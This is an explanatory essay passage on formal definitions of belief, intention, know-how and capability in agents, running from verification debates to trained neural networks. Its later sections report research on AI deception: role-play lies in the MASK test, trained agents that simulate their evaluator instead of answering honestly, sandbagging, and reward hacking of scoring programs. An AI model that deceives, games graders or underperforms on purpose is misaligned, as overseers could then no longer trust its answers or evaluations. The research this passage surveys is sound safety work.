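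A specification that covers only events and times can't distinguish a machine that tried to pay and failed from one that never tried, because "the machine pays" is false in both cases. If the language also includes intention, a designer can require agents to intend to keep their promises even when they can't guarantee success.

The definition gives no method for finding the preferred scenarios in a program. If an engineer infers them from what the robot does, saying that it intends to open the door adds nothing to her observations. She needs a way to identify them that doesn't depend on watching the robot. Suppose each keypad robot's memory has a slot for a goal, and that when the slot holds "open the door", the preferred scenarios are those in which the door opens. If the ascending and descending robots have this entry and the waiting robot does not, she can use the ascription of intention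 to distinguish the waiting robot from the other two before any of them moves.

### When intention leads to success

Singh proves that an agent will in fact bring about *p*, sooner or later, if it meets four conditions:

- it intends *p*;
- it keeps this intention long enough;
- it knows how to achieve *p*;
- it acts rationally, given its intention and its know-how.

The ascending robot, for example, has a plan for opening the door that takes at most three steps, and it acts on the plan by first entering 1. If the door stays locked, the robot still intends to open it, and at most two steps remain. Each entry shortens the rest of the plan, so the door is open after the third entry at the latest. The same reasoning works for longer plans, because all of Singh's plans have a finite depth.

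The fourth condition needs careful wording. The chapter *Combining Intentions and Know-How*, which proves a more detailed version of the theorem, requires the agent to choose an action after which, whatever the outcome, it will either have succeeded or still know how to succeed. Entering 1 a second time seems to meet this requirement, because the robot can still enter 2 and 3 afterwards. If the code is 3, the robot could therefore enter 1 forever and meet the requirement at every step. A designer has to rule this out by requiring the robot to follow one plan to its end.

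If any of the four conditions is missing, the door may stay locked:

| Missing condition | Example |
|---|---|
| Intention | The waiting robot knows how to open the door but never enters a code |
| Persistence | After one failure, the robot drops the goal and drives to its charger |
| Know-how | The keypad shuts down after two failures, and the robot has not yet tried the right code |
| Action | The robot cannot choose between three equally good first entries, so it makes none |

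The robot in the last row is like Buridan's donkey, which starves because it can't choose between two equally tempting bales of hay. The chapter's rule for choosing actions excludes such cases by requiring the agent to perform one of the suitable actions, no matter which. The agent's know-how must also fit its intention. Someone who intends to swim across a river can't count on succeeding if he only knows how to cross by walking over a bridge.

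Know-how already guarantees success on every scenario where the agent uses it. The theorem links that guarantee to the real scenario, which gives maintainers a way to diagnose failures. If the model is right and the door is still locked after enough time for three tries, at least one of the four conditions was not met, and a maintainer can check them one by one. The theorem does not predict which key a robot will press first, because the ascending and descending robots both meet all four conditions.

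Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque proved a different success theorem in 1990. They treated intention as a persistent goal. In the most stubborn form, an agent drops such a goal only when it believes that it has achieved the goal or never can. They also assumed that no agent keeps an unachieved goal forever. A robot that has opening the door as this kind of goal must therefore drop it at some point. If the robot never comes to believe that opening the door is impossible, it can drop the goal only because it believes that the door is open. If it is also always right about whether the door is open, the door will have opened.

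This argument does not mention know-how, and it would apply to a robot with a broken arm. *Combining Intentions and Know-How* objects that a change inside an agent, such as dropping a goal, cannot force events outside it: "Fanaticism is no cure for incompetence." Cohen and Levesque could answer that a robot with a broken arm would not satisfy their assumptions, because it would either keep trying forever or conclude that it can't succeed. That is true, but an engineer then can't confirm the assumptions for a particular robot without first finding out whether it can open the door. Singh derives rather than assumes that an agent meeting his conditions will eventually drop its intention, given that agents drop an intention once they have succeeded.

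How long an agent keeps an intention depends on its design. Rao and Georgeff distinguish three policies. Suppose somebody tells the robot that the door is welded shut. A blindly committed robot rejects any news that conflicts with its intention. A single-minded robot accepts the news and gives up the intention. An open-minded robot does the same, but also gives up the intention if its desires change, for example because the tenants no longer want the door open. Rao and Georgeff don't consider any policy right for every agent. An agent that reconsiders at every step has less time to act, but one that never reconsiders may finish a task that events have made pointless. The more readily a robot reconsiders, the harder it is to predict from its present intention what it will do an hour from now.

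### One specification, many programs

Suppose a client requires a robot to open the door by the third try if it has the goal of opening it. All six programs that try the codes in a fixed order comply, including the ascending and descending ones. If most doors in the building have the code 3, the descending robot will be much faster, but the requirement doesn't guarantee that the client will get that one. If she requires only that the robot *know how* to open the door, the waiting robot also complies.

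Brian Cantwell Smith's *The Limits of Correctness* (1985) describes a programmer who wants a program that factors numbers. She specifies that, given a number C, it must produce A and B such that A × B = C. She writes the program, proves that it meets the specification, and tries it on 14, expecting 2 and 7. It returns 1 and 14. She adds the condition that neither A nor B may be 1, and a new version returns −1 and −14. Both programs met their specifications, but neither specification included everything she took for granted.

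Nobody could list everything they take for granted about a physical device. Smith imagined a contract for a refrigerator that must keep its inside between 3 and 6 degrees, use no more than 200 watts and cost less than 100 dollars to make. A buyer would also expect it to weigh no more than a ton and not to throw out projectiles when someone opens the door. The contract could also exclude a good refrigerator, because no refrigerator stays below 6 degrees if someone unplugs it or runs a toaster inside it.

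Specifications often leave some of an agent's behaviour open deliberately. Singh wanted designers to specify what a household robot should achieve and leave the method to whoever builds it. Ladkin, in *Limiting Program Verification*, points out that a specification for bank transactions must allow for customers who arrive in any order and ask for any sums, since nobody can predict them. But an engineer who relies on the robot behaving in a particular way has to confirm that the specification requires it or check the program itself.

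### What a definition of intention leaves out

Singh's definition specifies what an agent intends, but not why. As with the pain in the toothache example, a side effect can count as intended. If a bell rings whenever the door opens, a robot that intends to open the door also intends the bell to ring, because the bell rings in every scenario the robot prefers. An engineer therefore can't tell from the ascription alone whether the robot is opening the door to ring the bell, or would still open it if somebody disconnected the bell.

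Smith observed that we don't expect people to follow instructions blindly, and that a court martial can punish a soldier for killing civilians even if he was under orders. We rely on people's judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation. People sometimes show such judgement, but that doesn't mean anyone knows what it consists of or could write it into a specification. Smith also asked whose intentions a "correct" program has to satisfy. The public may want peace, a president may take this to require a strong defence, and several steps later a technician writes a program that distinguishes a two-volt signal from a four-volt one. The program may do exactly what the technician intended without doing what the public wanted.

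Even if an engineer proves that the keypad robot enters a code only when it has stored a permission, the proof does not settle who is to blame if a burglar gave the permission. As with belief, a robot could also meet all these definitions without experiencing anything.

### Runs that the model leaves out

On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large group of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The moon had risen and was reflecting the radar signals. Nobody launched a counter-attack, because the people who assessed the threat thought an attack very unlikely. The system was new, and the Soviet leader, Khrushchev, was in New York.

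Smith used this case to argue that no proof can establish that a program will do what people intend. Designers first choose a model of the problem, then use it to write both the specification and the program. A "proof of correctness" shows that any system that obeys the program satisfies the specification. Since this only compares two formal descriptions, Smith proposed calling it relative consistency. It does not show that the model fits the world, and he held that nobody had a theory of how models relate to the world. A model has to ignore most details to be usable, but the machine acts in a world that contains all of them. He saw no reason to think that proving the 1960 system correct would have revealed the problem with the moon. Simulations have the same limitation, because they run on the same kind of model.

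The sticking sensor is a small version of the same problem, and so is a limit on Singh's success theorem. *Combining Intentions and Know-How* gives the example of its author, who knows how to drive to work only if his car doesn't break down and the bridge on his route doesn't collapse. If the model includes such accidents, then strictly speaking he doesn't know how to drive to work, and the theorem doesn't apply to him. If the model omits them, the theorem applies, but only under normal conditions. The chapter assumes that someone has already built a reasonable model.

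The philosopher James Fetzer drew a stronger conclusion in *Program verification* (1988). He accepted that one can prove things about an algorithm, which is a logical structure, but he regarded a program as a causal model of that structure. He held that a completely reliable method for guaranteeing how programs perform is "not even a theoretical possibility". According to Barwise, in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, Fetzer's reason was that computers are complex causal systems, whose behavior we can know only with the uncertainty of all empirical knowledge. Fetzer's main target was Tony Hoare, who had written in 1969 that one can in principle deduce all the consequences of executing a program "in any given environment" from its text alone. Barwise left out the words "in any given environment" when he quoted this sentence, and a reader, Richard Dudley, complained. Barwise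 replied that the missing words don't settle the dispute, because "environment" can mean either the physical surroundings or a mathematical description of them.

Ten verification researchers responded angrily in *Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili, Gerhart and colleagues, 1989). They wrote that Fetzer had attacked a parody, since their field did not claim to give an absolute guarantee of what happens on real hardware, and that he had ignored a large body of work on verifying compilers, operating systems and hardware. Fetzer replied in print that these are physical systems too, so the methods that apply to them don't give certainty. He denied having called verification useless, and said he objected to pursuing it in the belief that it can guarantee a program's performance.

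Other replies were more conciliatory. As Barwise reports, Bevier, Young and a different Smith argued that a physical logic gate behaves so much like its mathematical counterpart that the difference hardly matters, and that the aim is accurate prediction. Dobson and Randell thought that verification researchers had oversold their work, and that Fetzer had confused the reasons a program works with the reasons for believing it will. Barwise considered proofs about programs no more doubtful than other applied mathematics, because engineers understand computers well and can model them accurately. He was much less confident about modelling a computer's users and surroundings, since a good model of a user might have to include her beliefs about the program, her desires and her skill with a mouse.

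Ladkin objected to Smith that some programs, such as those that compute a mathematical function, don't need a model of the outside world. He also answered Fetzer in *Fetzer* (2019), a message to a mailing list, by pointing out that if a specification is true whatever happens, one line of logic proves that any real program on any real machine meets it. This refutes the claim that no such proof is possible. But a proof that the keypad robot will leave the door either open or not open doesn't help anyone predict which will happen.

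Fetzer was right that a proof can't guarantee what a physical machine will do, and the researchers who answered him mostly agreed. The practical question is how well the model fits, and Barwise's distinction matters most here. A robot's processor is easy to model accurately, but the robot's success also depends on the door, the keypad and the people nearby.

### What a proof still provides

*The Very Idea of Program Verification* (McCarthy, 1989), a draft reply to Fetzer, distinguishes illocutionary from perlocutionary specifications, using terms from the theory of speech acts. Ordering someone to do something is an illocutionary act, and getting him to do it is a perlocutionary one. McCarthy's example is a program that controls landings at an airport. Its illocutionary specification relates its inputs, outputs and data. For example, it may require that the program clear an aircraft to land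 only after the previous one has landed and left the runway. Whether the program meets this specification is a purely mathematical question. The perlocutionary specification is that the aircraft land safely.

To derive the second specification from the first, a designer has to assume that the sensors locate the aircraft correctly, messages get through, pilots obey, the aircraft work properly, and no aircraft outside the system are using the airport. With a mathematical theory of these matters, she can prove that the second specification follows from the first. The proof depends on an explicit list of assumptions, and she can test each one or monitor it while the system runs.

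For the keypad robot, the illocutionary specification might be that the program sends the arm a code it has not yet tried, as long as the sensor reads "locked" and such a code remains. The perlocutionary specification is that the door is open by the third try. The proof that connects them needs at least these assumptions:

| Assumption | Possible check |
|---|---|
| The sensor reports the bolt's position correctly | Compare it with a second sensor on the door |
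| The code is 1, 2 or 3 and does not change | Have the keypad send a signal whenever someone changes the code |
| The arm presses the key that the program selects | Have the keypad report each key it receives |
| The right code releases the bolt | Test the lock at regular intervals |

Ladkin recommends writing such assumptions into the specification, for example "either the hardware has failed or the door is open by the third try". If an engineer has proved that the program meets this specification and the door is still locked after the third try, the hardware has failed, and she should call a hardware engineer rather than a programmer. For systems that depend on people, he suggests specifying that if the operator does what the specification requires of her, the system does what it should.

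The list will never be complete. McCarthy noted that a verified program can still fail because the machine breaks down, its manual is wrong, the compiler contains an error, the program that checked the proof is faulty, or the specification is not what the client wanted. Smith agreed that trying to prove a program correct often exposes mistakes, because it forces designers to state their model in full. But he thought nobody would accept a program that had never run in its real surroundings, and that a proof could only supplement that experience.

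A designer can also use the model to help the robot detect that something has gone wrong. If all the assumptions hold, the robot's memory can never contain the reading "locked" together with failures for all three codes, so the program can raise an alarm in that state. The alarm would show that some assumption is false, though not which one. It would not catch every fault. If the sensor sticks at "open" while the bolt is still in place, the robot stops trying, leaves the door locked and never reaches the alarm state, so only the second sensor would reveal the problem.

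## Can the definitions be applied to trained neural networks?

Suppose the building's owner replaces the keypad robot's program with a neural network that learned its behaviour from data. The network receives the latest sensor reading and a list of the codes already tried. It processes these inputs through several layers of arithmetic, using numbers called weights, and outputs the next code to enter. It has learned to try the codes in ascending order, so nobody watching could tell the new robot from the old one.

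The network has no belief base. Training adjusted its weights until the robot performed well, and nobody labelled any weight "the code is not 1". A tester can't apply the storage definition of belief because there are no labelled beliefs to look up, and she can't apply Konolige's definition because she has no list of the network's inference rules.

Information-based knowledge doesn't require stored sentences, and for this small network the designer can use the same runs as before. For a language model, however, there is no agreed list of possible runs. Its local state includes the text it has received, and anyone can type "the door is locked" when the door is open. As with the sticking sensor, what the model knows depends on whether the designer includes runs with false messages.

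Some AI systems do keep written records. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) discusses language agents, in which an ordinary program surrounds a language model and stores observations and plans as English sentences. Its main example is a simulated town called Smallville, whose inhabitants each have a "memory stream" of such sentences. One inhabitant, whose initial description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, invited the others and asked what they would like to do there. According to the paper, the best candidate for such an agent's belief that *p* is a sentence in its memory stream with *p* as its content.

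A tester can look up that sentence, as she can in AgentSpeak. But AgentSpeak has fixed rules for what the program does with a stored fact, whereas in Smallville a stored sentence affects an agent's behaviour only if the language model selects it as relevant and then uses it. The storage definition still applies, but it is less useful for predicting what the agent will do.

### Belief as a pattern of behaviour

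Another approach defines belief by what the agent does, without looking inside the network. In *Honesty Is the Best Policy*, Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues (2023) count an agent as believing a proposition if it acts as though it had observed that the proposition was true, and would act differently if it observed that the proposition was false.

Suppose the robot can read a label beside the keypad. After 1 and 2 have failed, it enters 3. It would do the same if it read on the label that the code is 3, but it would call an engineer if it read that the code is not 3. So the robot believes that the code is 3, and the tester can establish this without knowing anything about the weights.

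At the start of the task, the definition oddly implies that the robot believes the code is 1, although the robot has no evidence for that and merely tries the codes in order. This is because it enters 1, exactly as it would if the label said that the code is 1, and would enter 2 if the label said that the code is not 1.

The tester can avoid this result by giving the robot more options. Suppose a wrong code sets off an alarm, and the robot can ask the building's manager for the code instead. A robot that had read the code on a label would enter it at once, so a robot that asks the manager isn't acting as though it had observed that the code is 1. A tester can learn much more about what an agent takes to be true from many well-designed choices than from one.

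### Recovering a world model from an agent's choices

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a theorem about how much an analyst can learn this way. They assume a world with finitely many states, in which the agent always sees the present state, has at least two actions, and can get from any state to any other. The probability of each next state depends only on the present state and the action, and never changes.

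The robot's original task doesn't fit these assumptions, because the code is hidden and the door never locks again after it opens. Suppose instead that the robot can see the code, the door locks whenever it closes, and the bolt sometimes jams, so entering the right code opens the door with probability 0.8.

A goal in this framework is a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching the keypad and then having the door open at the next step, or a choice between several such sequences. The depth of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. An agent is capable to degree *n* with failure rate δ if, for every goal of depth *n* or less,

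P(the agent achieves the goal) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(the best possible agent achieves it).

With δ = 0.2, for example, the agent is always at least 80 per cent as likely to succeed as the best possible agent. Richens and colleagues prove that an analyst can use the choices of any such agent to estimate every transition probability in its world. If *p* is the true probability and *p̂* is the estimate, then

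|*p̂* − *p*| ≤ √( 2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For the bolt, with *p* = 0.8, the largest possible errors are these:

| Depth of goals, *n* | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| 101 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

An agent that often fails still reveals a lot about its world if it can handle long sequences of subgoals.

In the proof, an analyst offers the agent pairs of bets. For example, the analyst gives a robot the goal of either pressing the left button and then having the door open at most 7 times in the next 10 attempts, or pressing the right button and then having it open more than 7 times. Pressing a button commits the robot to that alternative. The analyst then repeats this with other numbers in place of 7.

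| Number in the bet | Chance of at most that many openings | Chance of more |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 32% | 68% |
| 8 | 62% | 38% |
| 9 | 89% | 11% |

A perfect agent presses the right button when the number is 7 and the left button when it is 8, so the analyst concludes that the door opens in about 8 attempts out of 10. An agent with δ = 0.5 may choose the worse bet if it is at least half as likely to succeed as the better one. It can do so at 8, but not at 7 or 9. It therefore first presses the left button at 8 or 9, and the analyst's estimate is 0.8 or 0.9.

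The theorem doesn't apply to agents whose goals concern only the next step. A robot whose only goal is to have the door open immediately will enter the right code whether the bolt works 80 per cent or 20 per cent of the time, so we can't infer the bolt's reliability from the robot's choice. Richens and colleagues prove that even an optimal agent of this kind need not have learned any transition probabilities.

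An agent could also meet the definition without having learned that a rare event ever happens. If the bolt jammed in some other way once in 100 attempts, the error bound for that event at depth 101 and δ = 0.2 would be about 0.016, which is larger than the event's probability of 0.01.

Richens and colleagues also tested the method on less reliable agents, trained in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. A simplified version of the method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, and the error shrank as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. This is encouraging, but a world of 20 states is tiny compared with the one a language model's users write about.

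Language models also differ from the agents in the theorem because they usually choose their outputs partly at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random, if δ is less than 1/2. Without this limit, an agent could toss a coin to decide which button to press and then pursue the chosen bet as well as possible. It would succeed exactly half the time, which is at least half as often as the best agent, but its choice of button would be uninformative. Allowing randomness weakens the bound. At depth 101 and δ = 0.2, the largest possible error for the bolt is about 0.11 instead of 0.06. Cifuentes also shows that the agent needs to be good at only a much smaller set of goals, and extends the result to agents that see only part of the state.

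Richens and colleagues prove that a capable agent's policy, meaning its complete set of responses to histories and goals, contains enough information to reconstruct the transition probabilities of its environment. They don't claim that the agent uses this information to plan, or that it knows how its world works in a deeper sense. A table that listed the right action for every history and goal would satisfy the theorem without doing any reasoning. In this respect the result resembles information-based knowledge, the definition under which the old robot knew the code from a counter.

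The term "world model" adds to the confusion. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists several current uses, including video generators, learned simulators and systems that predict both observations and actions. Two engineers who say that a network "has a world model" may therefore mean different things.

### What behaviour leaves undecided

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) show in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* that an analyst may know every probability in an agent's training environment and still be unable to predict what the agent will do when that environment changes. They represent the agent by an internal causal model and define a belief as any probabilistic statement that follows from the model, such as "this treatment works with probability 0.8". They claim only that such a model describes the network's behaviour, not that the network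 contains one.

They call an agent "grounded" in an environment if its beliefs about the effects of its decisions match the real effects there. This use of "grounded" refers to the agent's accuracy and differs from the sense used so far.

Bellot and colleagues' main example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. A patient's blood pressure also affects the outcome. The AI is grounded in its training environment, so it knows how often each treatment works there. Its developers want to use it for patients who take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at a favourable value. Bellot and colleagues construct two causal models that agree on everything observed in training but imply opposite treatment choices for these patients.

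| | Good outcomes, treatment 0 | Good outcomes, treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| In training, both causal models | 40% | 60% |
| With the second drug, one causal model | 20% | 80% |
| With the second drug, the other causal model | 80% | 40% |

An observer who has seen only the training behaviour can't tell which causal model describes the AI, so she can't tell which treatment it will prefer.

The behaviour does narrow the possibilities. In training, 40 per cent of patients already had the favourable blood pressure, and the second drug changes nothing for them. All of them did well on treatment 1, and half of them, or 20 per cent of all patients, did well on treatment 0. The drug's effect on the other 60 per cent is unknown, so treatment 1 could succeed for anywhere from 40 to 100 per cent of all patients, and treatment 0 for 20 to 80 per cent. Because these ranges overlap, the observer can't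 rule out either choice.

She could rule out a treatment if the new conditions were more like those in training. Suppose 90 per cent of the training patients had the favourable blood pressure, and the corresponding figures were 80 per cent for treatment 1 and 40 per cent for treatment 0. The ranges would then be 80 to 90 and 40 to 50, so an AI that chooses what it expects to work best would never choose treatment 0. Bellot and colleagues give an exact condition for when such a prediction is possible. They also prove that if the AI learns that something has changed but not how, nobody can rule out any choice from its past behaviour.

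These results assume that the agent always does what its causal model recommends, and that the observer knows what the agent is trying to achieve. Weaker assumptions widen the ranges. Even under the strong assumptions, an observer can't answer some questions from behaviour alone, such as whether an agent regards its decisions as fair, if "fair" means that a person in another group would have fared equally well.

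### Looking for beliefs inside the network

Behaviour was even less informative about the language models of 2024. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) note that offering a person bets for money can reveal what they believe, but a language model can't receive a payment and may have no interest in one. Language agents like those in Smallville now give observers more behaviour to study. Researchers can also read every number inside a network, change any of them and run it again, which they can't do with a person.

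Herrmann and Levinstein propose looking for an internal representation of truth, a mechanism by which the network tags a sentence as true or false, perhaps with some level of confidence, and uses the tag to compute its output. The usual tool is a probe, a separate program that takes some of the network's internal activity as input and tries to predict whether the network treats a sentence as true. They compare probing to inferring from a brain scan whether a person believes a claim.

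A probe that gives plausible answers may be detecting something other than belief, so they set four standards for a candidate representation. The table shows how the standards apply to the network that controls the keypad robot.

| Standard | What it requires, roughly | How the robot's network could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The tags are mostly right where the network has good information | "The door is locked" gets the right tag only half the time, though the sensor works |
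| Coherence | The tags fit together logically | "The code is 3" and "the code is not 3" both get the tag "true" |
| Uniformity | The same representation works across different subjects | The probe can read tags for sentences about doors but not about lights |
| Use | The network relies on the tags when it produces its output | Changing the tag on "the code is 3" never changes which key it presses |

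Herrmann and Levinstein treat these standards as matters of degree, so the more fully a representation meets them, the more useful it is to call it a belief. The old robot's counter shows why they need more than one standard. It is accurate, and the program uses it to choose the next code. But it does badly on uniformity because it represents only the number of failed tries and what follows from that.

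A probe can give misleading results. Richens and colleagues observe that when researchers train a probe with labelled examples, it may be unclear whether the information is in the network, the probe or both together. Suppose the robot's network represents "1 has failed" and "2 has failed" separately, without ever combining them. A sufficiently complex probe could compute from these that the code is 3 and output this as the network's belief. The choice between stored and derivable belief arises here too, but the inference takes place in the probe.

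Sceptics such as Murray Shanahan have argued that a bare language model doesn't really know anything, because it only predicts sequences of words. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses what training rewards with how the network achieves it. Evolution selected people for reproduction, yet they track the truth at least some of the time because doing so helps them reproduce. A network might likewise track truth because this helps it predict text. The reply shows that such a network could have beliefs, but Herrmann and Levinstein accept that existing networks may not meet their standards.

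In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) sets the more ambitious goal of interpreting AI systems in terms of propositional attitudes, such as belief, desire or subjective probability towards a proposition. He considers the central challenge to be "thought logging", building a system that records all of an AI's relevant attitudes over time. A log for the keypad robot might record that it believes the door is locked, wants it open, and gives the code 3 a probability of 1/2. To record even one attitude, the logging system needs a rule for which internal states count as that attitude, so thought logging requires a grounding and can't replace one.

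The lack of such a rule affects people who want to catch AI systems lying. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) examines what it would take to test a lie detector for language models. The tester needs examples she can confidently label as honest or deceptive, and the label depends on what the network believed at the time.

One common method is to place the language model in a story that encourages deception. In an example from a test set called MASK, the model plays a secret service agent who has to tell the President whether there was a security breach at the facility he guards. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro denied the breach, but it described its own rigid posture and steady voice, as a novelist would. Smith and colleagues doubt that the model believed it was in that situation. When they asked several language models whether such instructions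 were likely to come from real users, the larger and newer ones mostly answered that they were not. The label "deceptive" may be wrong if the model was writing dialogue for a character who lies, since an author who does that isn't lying.

In another case, the instructions seem to change the belief itself. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different language model, and then asked about its identity. When they told it to stop role-playing and describe itself, it usually still claimed to be Qwen. After the MASK stories, the same request almost always led it to give its real identity. Smith and colleagues conclude that the instruction probably changed what Gemini believed about itself, so that its false answer was sincere. A tester might still label the answer "I am Qwen" a lie, because Gemini gives its real name in other conversations.

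This conclusion also rests on behaviour, and Smith and colleagues acknowledge that a network keeping up a lie would behave in the same way. Asking a question in several wordings is often enough to establish what a language model believes, but not when the model may be maintaining a deception. The chain of thought, the reasoning that many language models write out before answering, gives clear evidence when it includes a stated intention to deceive. But it isn't always a faithful record, and a more capable network might deceive without writing anything down.

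### Honest answers and correct grades

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) study the related problem of training an AI to report what it believes about matters its developers can't check. They assume that the agent has beliefs about its environment and represent them with a causal influence diagram, a graph with arrows from causes to effects. Its variables describe the world, the agent's decisions and the agent's rewards. A second diagram represents the real environment.

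Suppose somebody asks the agent for the value of a variable Y, and it answers *y*. Then:

- The answer is truthful if and only if Y = *y* in the real environment.
- The answer is honest if and only if, by the agent's own diagram and given what it observes, no other value of Y is more probable than *y*.

In the main example, an AI weather reporter receives measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind, and has to say whether the sun was shining, which nobody measured. Suppose the reporter's own diagram gives sunshine a probability of 70 per cent when the measurements show warm, dry and calm weather.

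| Answer | The sun was shining | The sun was not shining |
|---|---|---|
| "Sunny" | Honest and truthful | Honest but not truthful |
| "Not sunny" | Neither | Truthful but not honest |

An honest answer is only a best guess and need not reach a minimum probability. If somebody asks the keypad robot for the code before its first try, "1", "2" and "3" are all honest answers, though each has a probability of 1/3.

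An honest agent can be wrong because its information or its diagram is poor. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a football referee who wrongly thinks his linesmen have taken bribes, and so overrules their accurate calls. They prove that if an agent's observations are enough to settle the answer, and the agent is capable enough, its honest answers are exactly the truthful ones. Rewarding true answers in training therefore looks like a promising way to produce an honest agent.

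The developers don't know whether the sun was shining either, so they can only reward the answer that their evaluator, a person or a program, considers most likely. Friedl and colleagues use the term "evaluation simulator" for an agent that always gives the answer the evaluator would consider true. They prove two theorems about when training produces one.

Under Theorem 5.1, if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes in training, every robustly capable agent is dishonest and simulates the evaluator. The evaluator makes learnable mistakes if, in some training situation, the answer most likely to be true given what the agent observes differs from the answer the evaluator is most likely to accept. An agent is robustly capable if it chooses the best policy for its reward under every change in the environment's probabilities that the theorem considers.

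Suppose the evaluator rejects "sunny" on nine out of ten cold, sunny days. On such a day the true answer earns the reward with probability 0.1 and the false one with probability 0.9, so an agent that maximizes its reward gives the false one. Random mistakes are less harmful, because if the evaluator instead misjudges one answer in ten at random, the true answer still earns more.

The theorem holds for almost all diagrams that have a single decision and a single reward and meet two further conditions: the best policy depends on the probabilities in the environment, and the agent's answer affects nothing in the environment except the reward.

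Theorem 5.2 covers an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training but would make some in a situation outside training. A training method is indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it could produce either. If the method is indifferent between agents that are robustly capable in the training situations, it may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.

Correct grades don't prevent this. Suppose the evaluator calls a day sunny if it was dry and warmer than 15 degrees, and that this rule happens to give the right answer in every training report.

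| Day | Agent that reports its belief | Agent that imitates the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| In training: warm, dry and sunny | "Sunny" | "Sunny" |
| In training: cool, wet and cloudy | "Not sunny" | "Not sunny" |
| After training: cold, dry and sunny | "Sunny" | "Not sunny" |

Both agents give the same answers throughout training and earn the same reward, so the developers cannot tell from the grades which one they have. More reports of the same kind would not help. The developers could add cold, sunny days and grade them correctly, but the same problem would arise in any other situation that the evaluator misjudges and the training leaves out.

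"Impossibility" in the paper's title means that a guarantee is impossible. Theorem 5.2 states that such training *may* produce an evaluation simulator, but doesn't establish how likely this is. The way networks learn might make honest reporting more or less likely. The theorem also doesn't cover methods that can distinguish the two agents, for example by examining their internal activity, and Friedl and colleagues suggest this as a direction for further work.

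For simplicity, the definition of honesty assumes that the agent's diagram has the same variables as the real one and that the agent is never mistaken about what it observes. The assumption about observation is weaker than it sounds, because a robot with a sticking sensor satisfies it if the robot is right that the *reading* is "locked", even when the door is open. The assumption about variables is harder to defend for an advanced AI, which may represent the world using quite different variables from its developers. Friedl and colleagues ask what would count as an honest answer to a question about a variable that has no counterpart in the agent's diagram.

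Applying the definition to an actual network also requires finding the agent's own diagram. Friedl and colleagues show what follows from a given diagram, but not how to find it. The results of Bellot and colleagues imply that behaviour alone generally won't identify it, and probes have the difficulties described above. The definition of an honest answer is therefore exact, but there is not yet an established way to apply it to today's language models.

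### What a trained network can do

Definitions of ability are easier to apply to trained networks, because many of them don't refer to stored sentences. A network that always gives the same output for the same input is a uniform strategy, since it can't respond to anything outside its local state. Only a few local states can occur before the door opens, so an engineer can run the keypad robot's network on each one and confirm that the door opens by the third try. But a language model may receive more different texts than anyone could test, so she has to rely on testing a sample.

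Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, revive the conditional account for such systems. Roughly, a network has the capability to do something if it would reliably succeed at it if it tried. A language model that has learned to refuse a question may therefore still be capable of answering it, because a refusal isn't an attempt. But a tester needs a way to tell when a network is trying, which is particularly hard if it may be underperforming on purpose.

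*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) avoids the word "try" and defines capability by average performance. The tester chooses a distribution Q of tasks, a distribution P of ways of wording them, and a score *m* for each attempt. The network has the capability if

E[*m*(*q*, *p*)] ≥ τ

where E is the average over tasks *q* from Q and wordings *p* from P, and τ is a baseline. The average must be clearly above the baseline and must survive small changes in the wording. A capability is latent if the right prompt, or a direct adjustment of the network's internal activity, can bring it out, and absent if the network would need further training.

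Whether a network has a capability in this sense depends heavily on the choice of tasks. Suppose the keypad robot's network always opens doors that allow unlimited tries, and opens two-thirds of doors whose keypads shut down after two failures. In a building with equal numbers of each kind, it succeeds 83 per cent of the time. In a building where nine doors in ten are of the second kind, it succeeds 70 per cent of the time. With a baseline of 75 per cent, the network has the capability to open doors only in the first building.

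METR, an organization that tests AI systems, measures ability by the length of the tasks a system can complete. It records how long skilled people need for each task and fits a curve for how the system's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the curve passes through 50 per cent. A tester can define an 80 per cent horizon in the same way, and the two can be far apart. Suppose the success rate on tasks that take people *t* minutes is

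1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where *h* is the 50 per cent horizon and β determines how steeply the curve falls. Two systems with *h* = 240 both have a horizon of four hours at 50 per cent. If β is 1 for one of them, its 80 per cent horizon is one hour. If β is 1/2 for the other, its 80 per cent horizon is only 15 minutes. A client who can check the work and simply run the system again may care most about the four hours. One who has to rely on every result should look at the shorter figures, and even those allow one failure in five.

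The tester also has to decide what counts as success. Suppose that in 100 attempts at tasks of a certain length, a system solves 45 properly, passes 15 by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program, and fails 40. The success rate is 60 per cent if she counts the 15 as successes, 45 per cent if she counts them as failures, and about 53 per cent (45 out of 85) if she leaves them out. Tasks of this length are therefore beyond the system's 50 per cent horizon only if she counts the 15 as failures.
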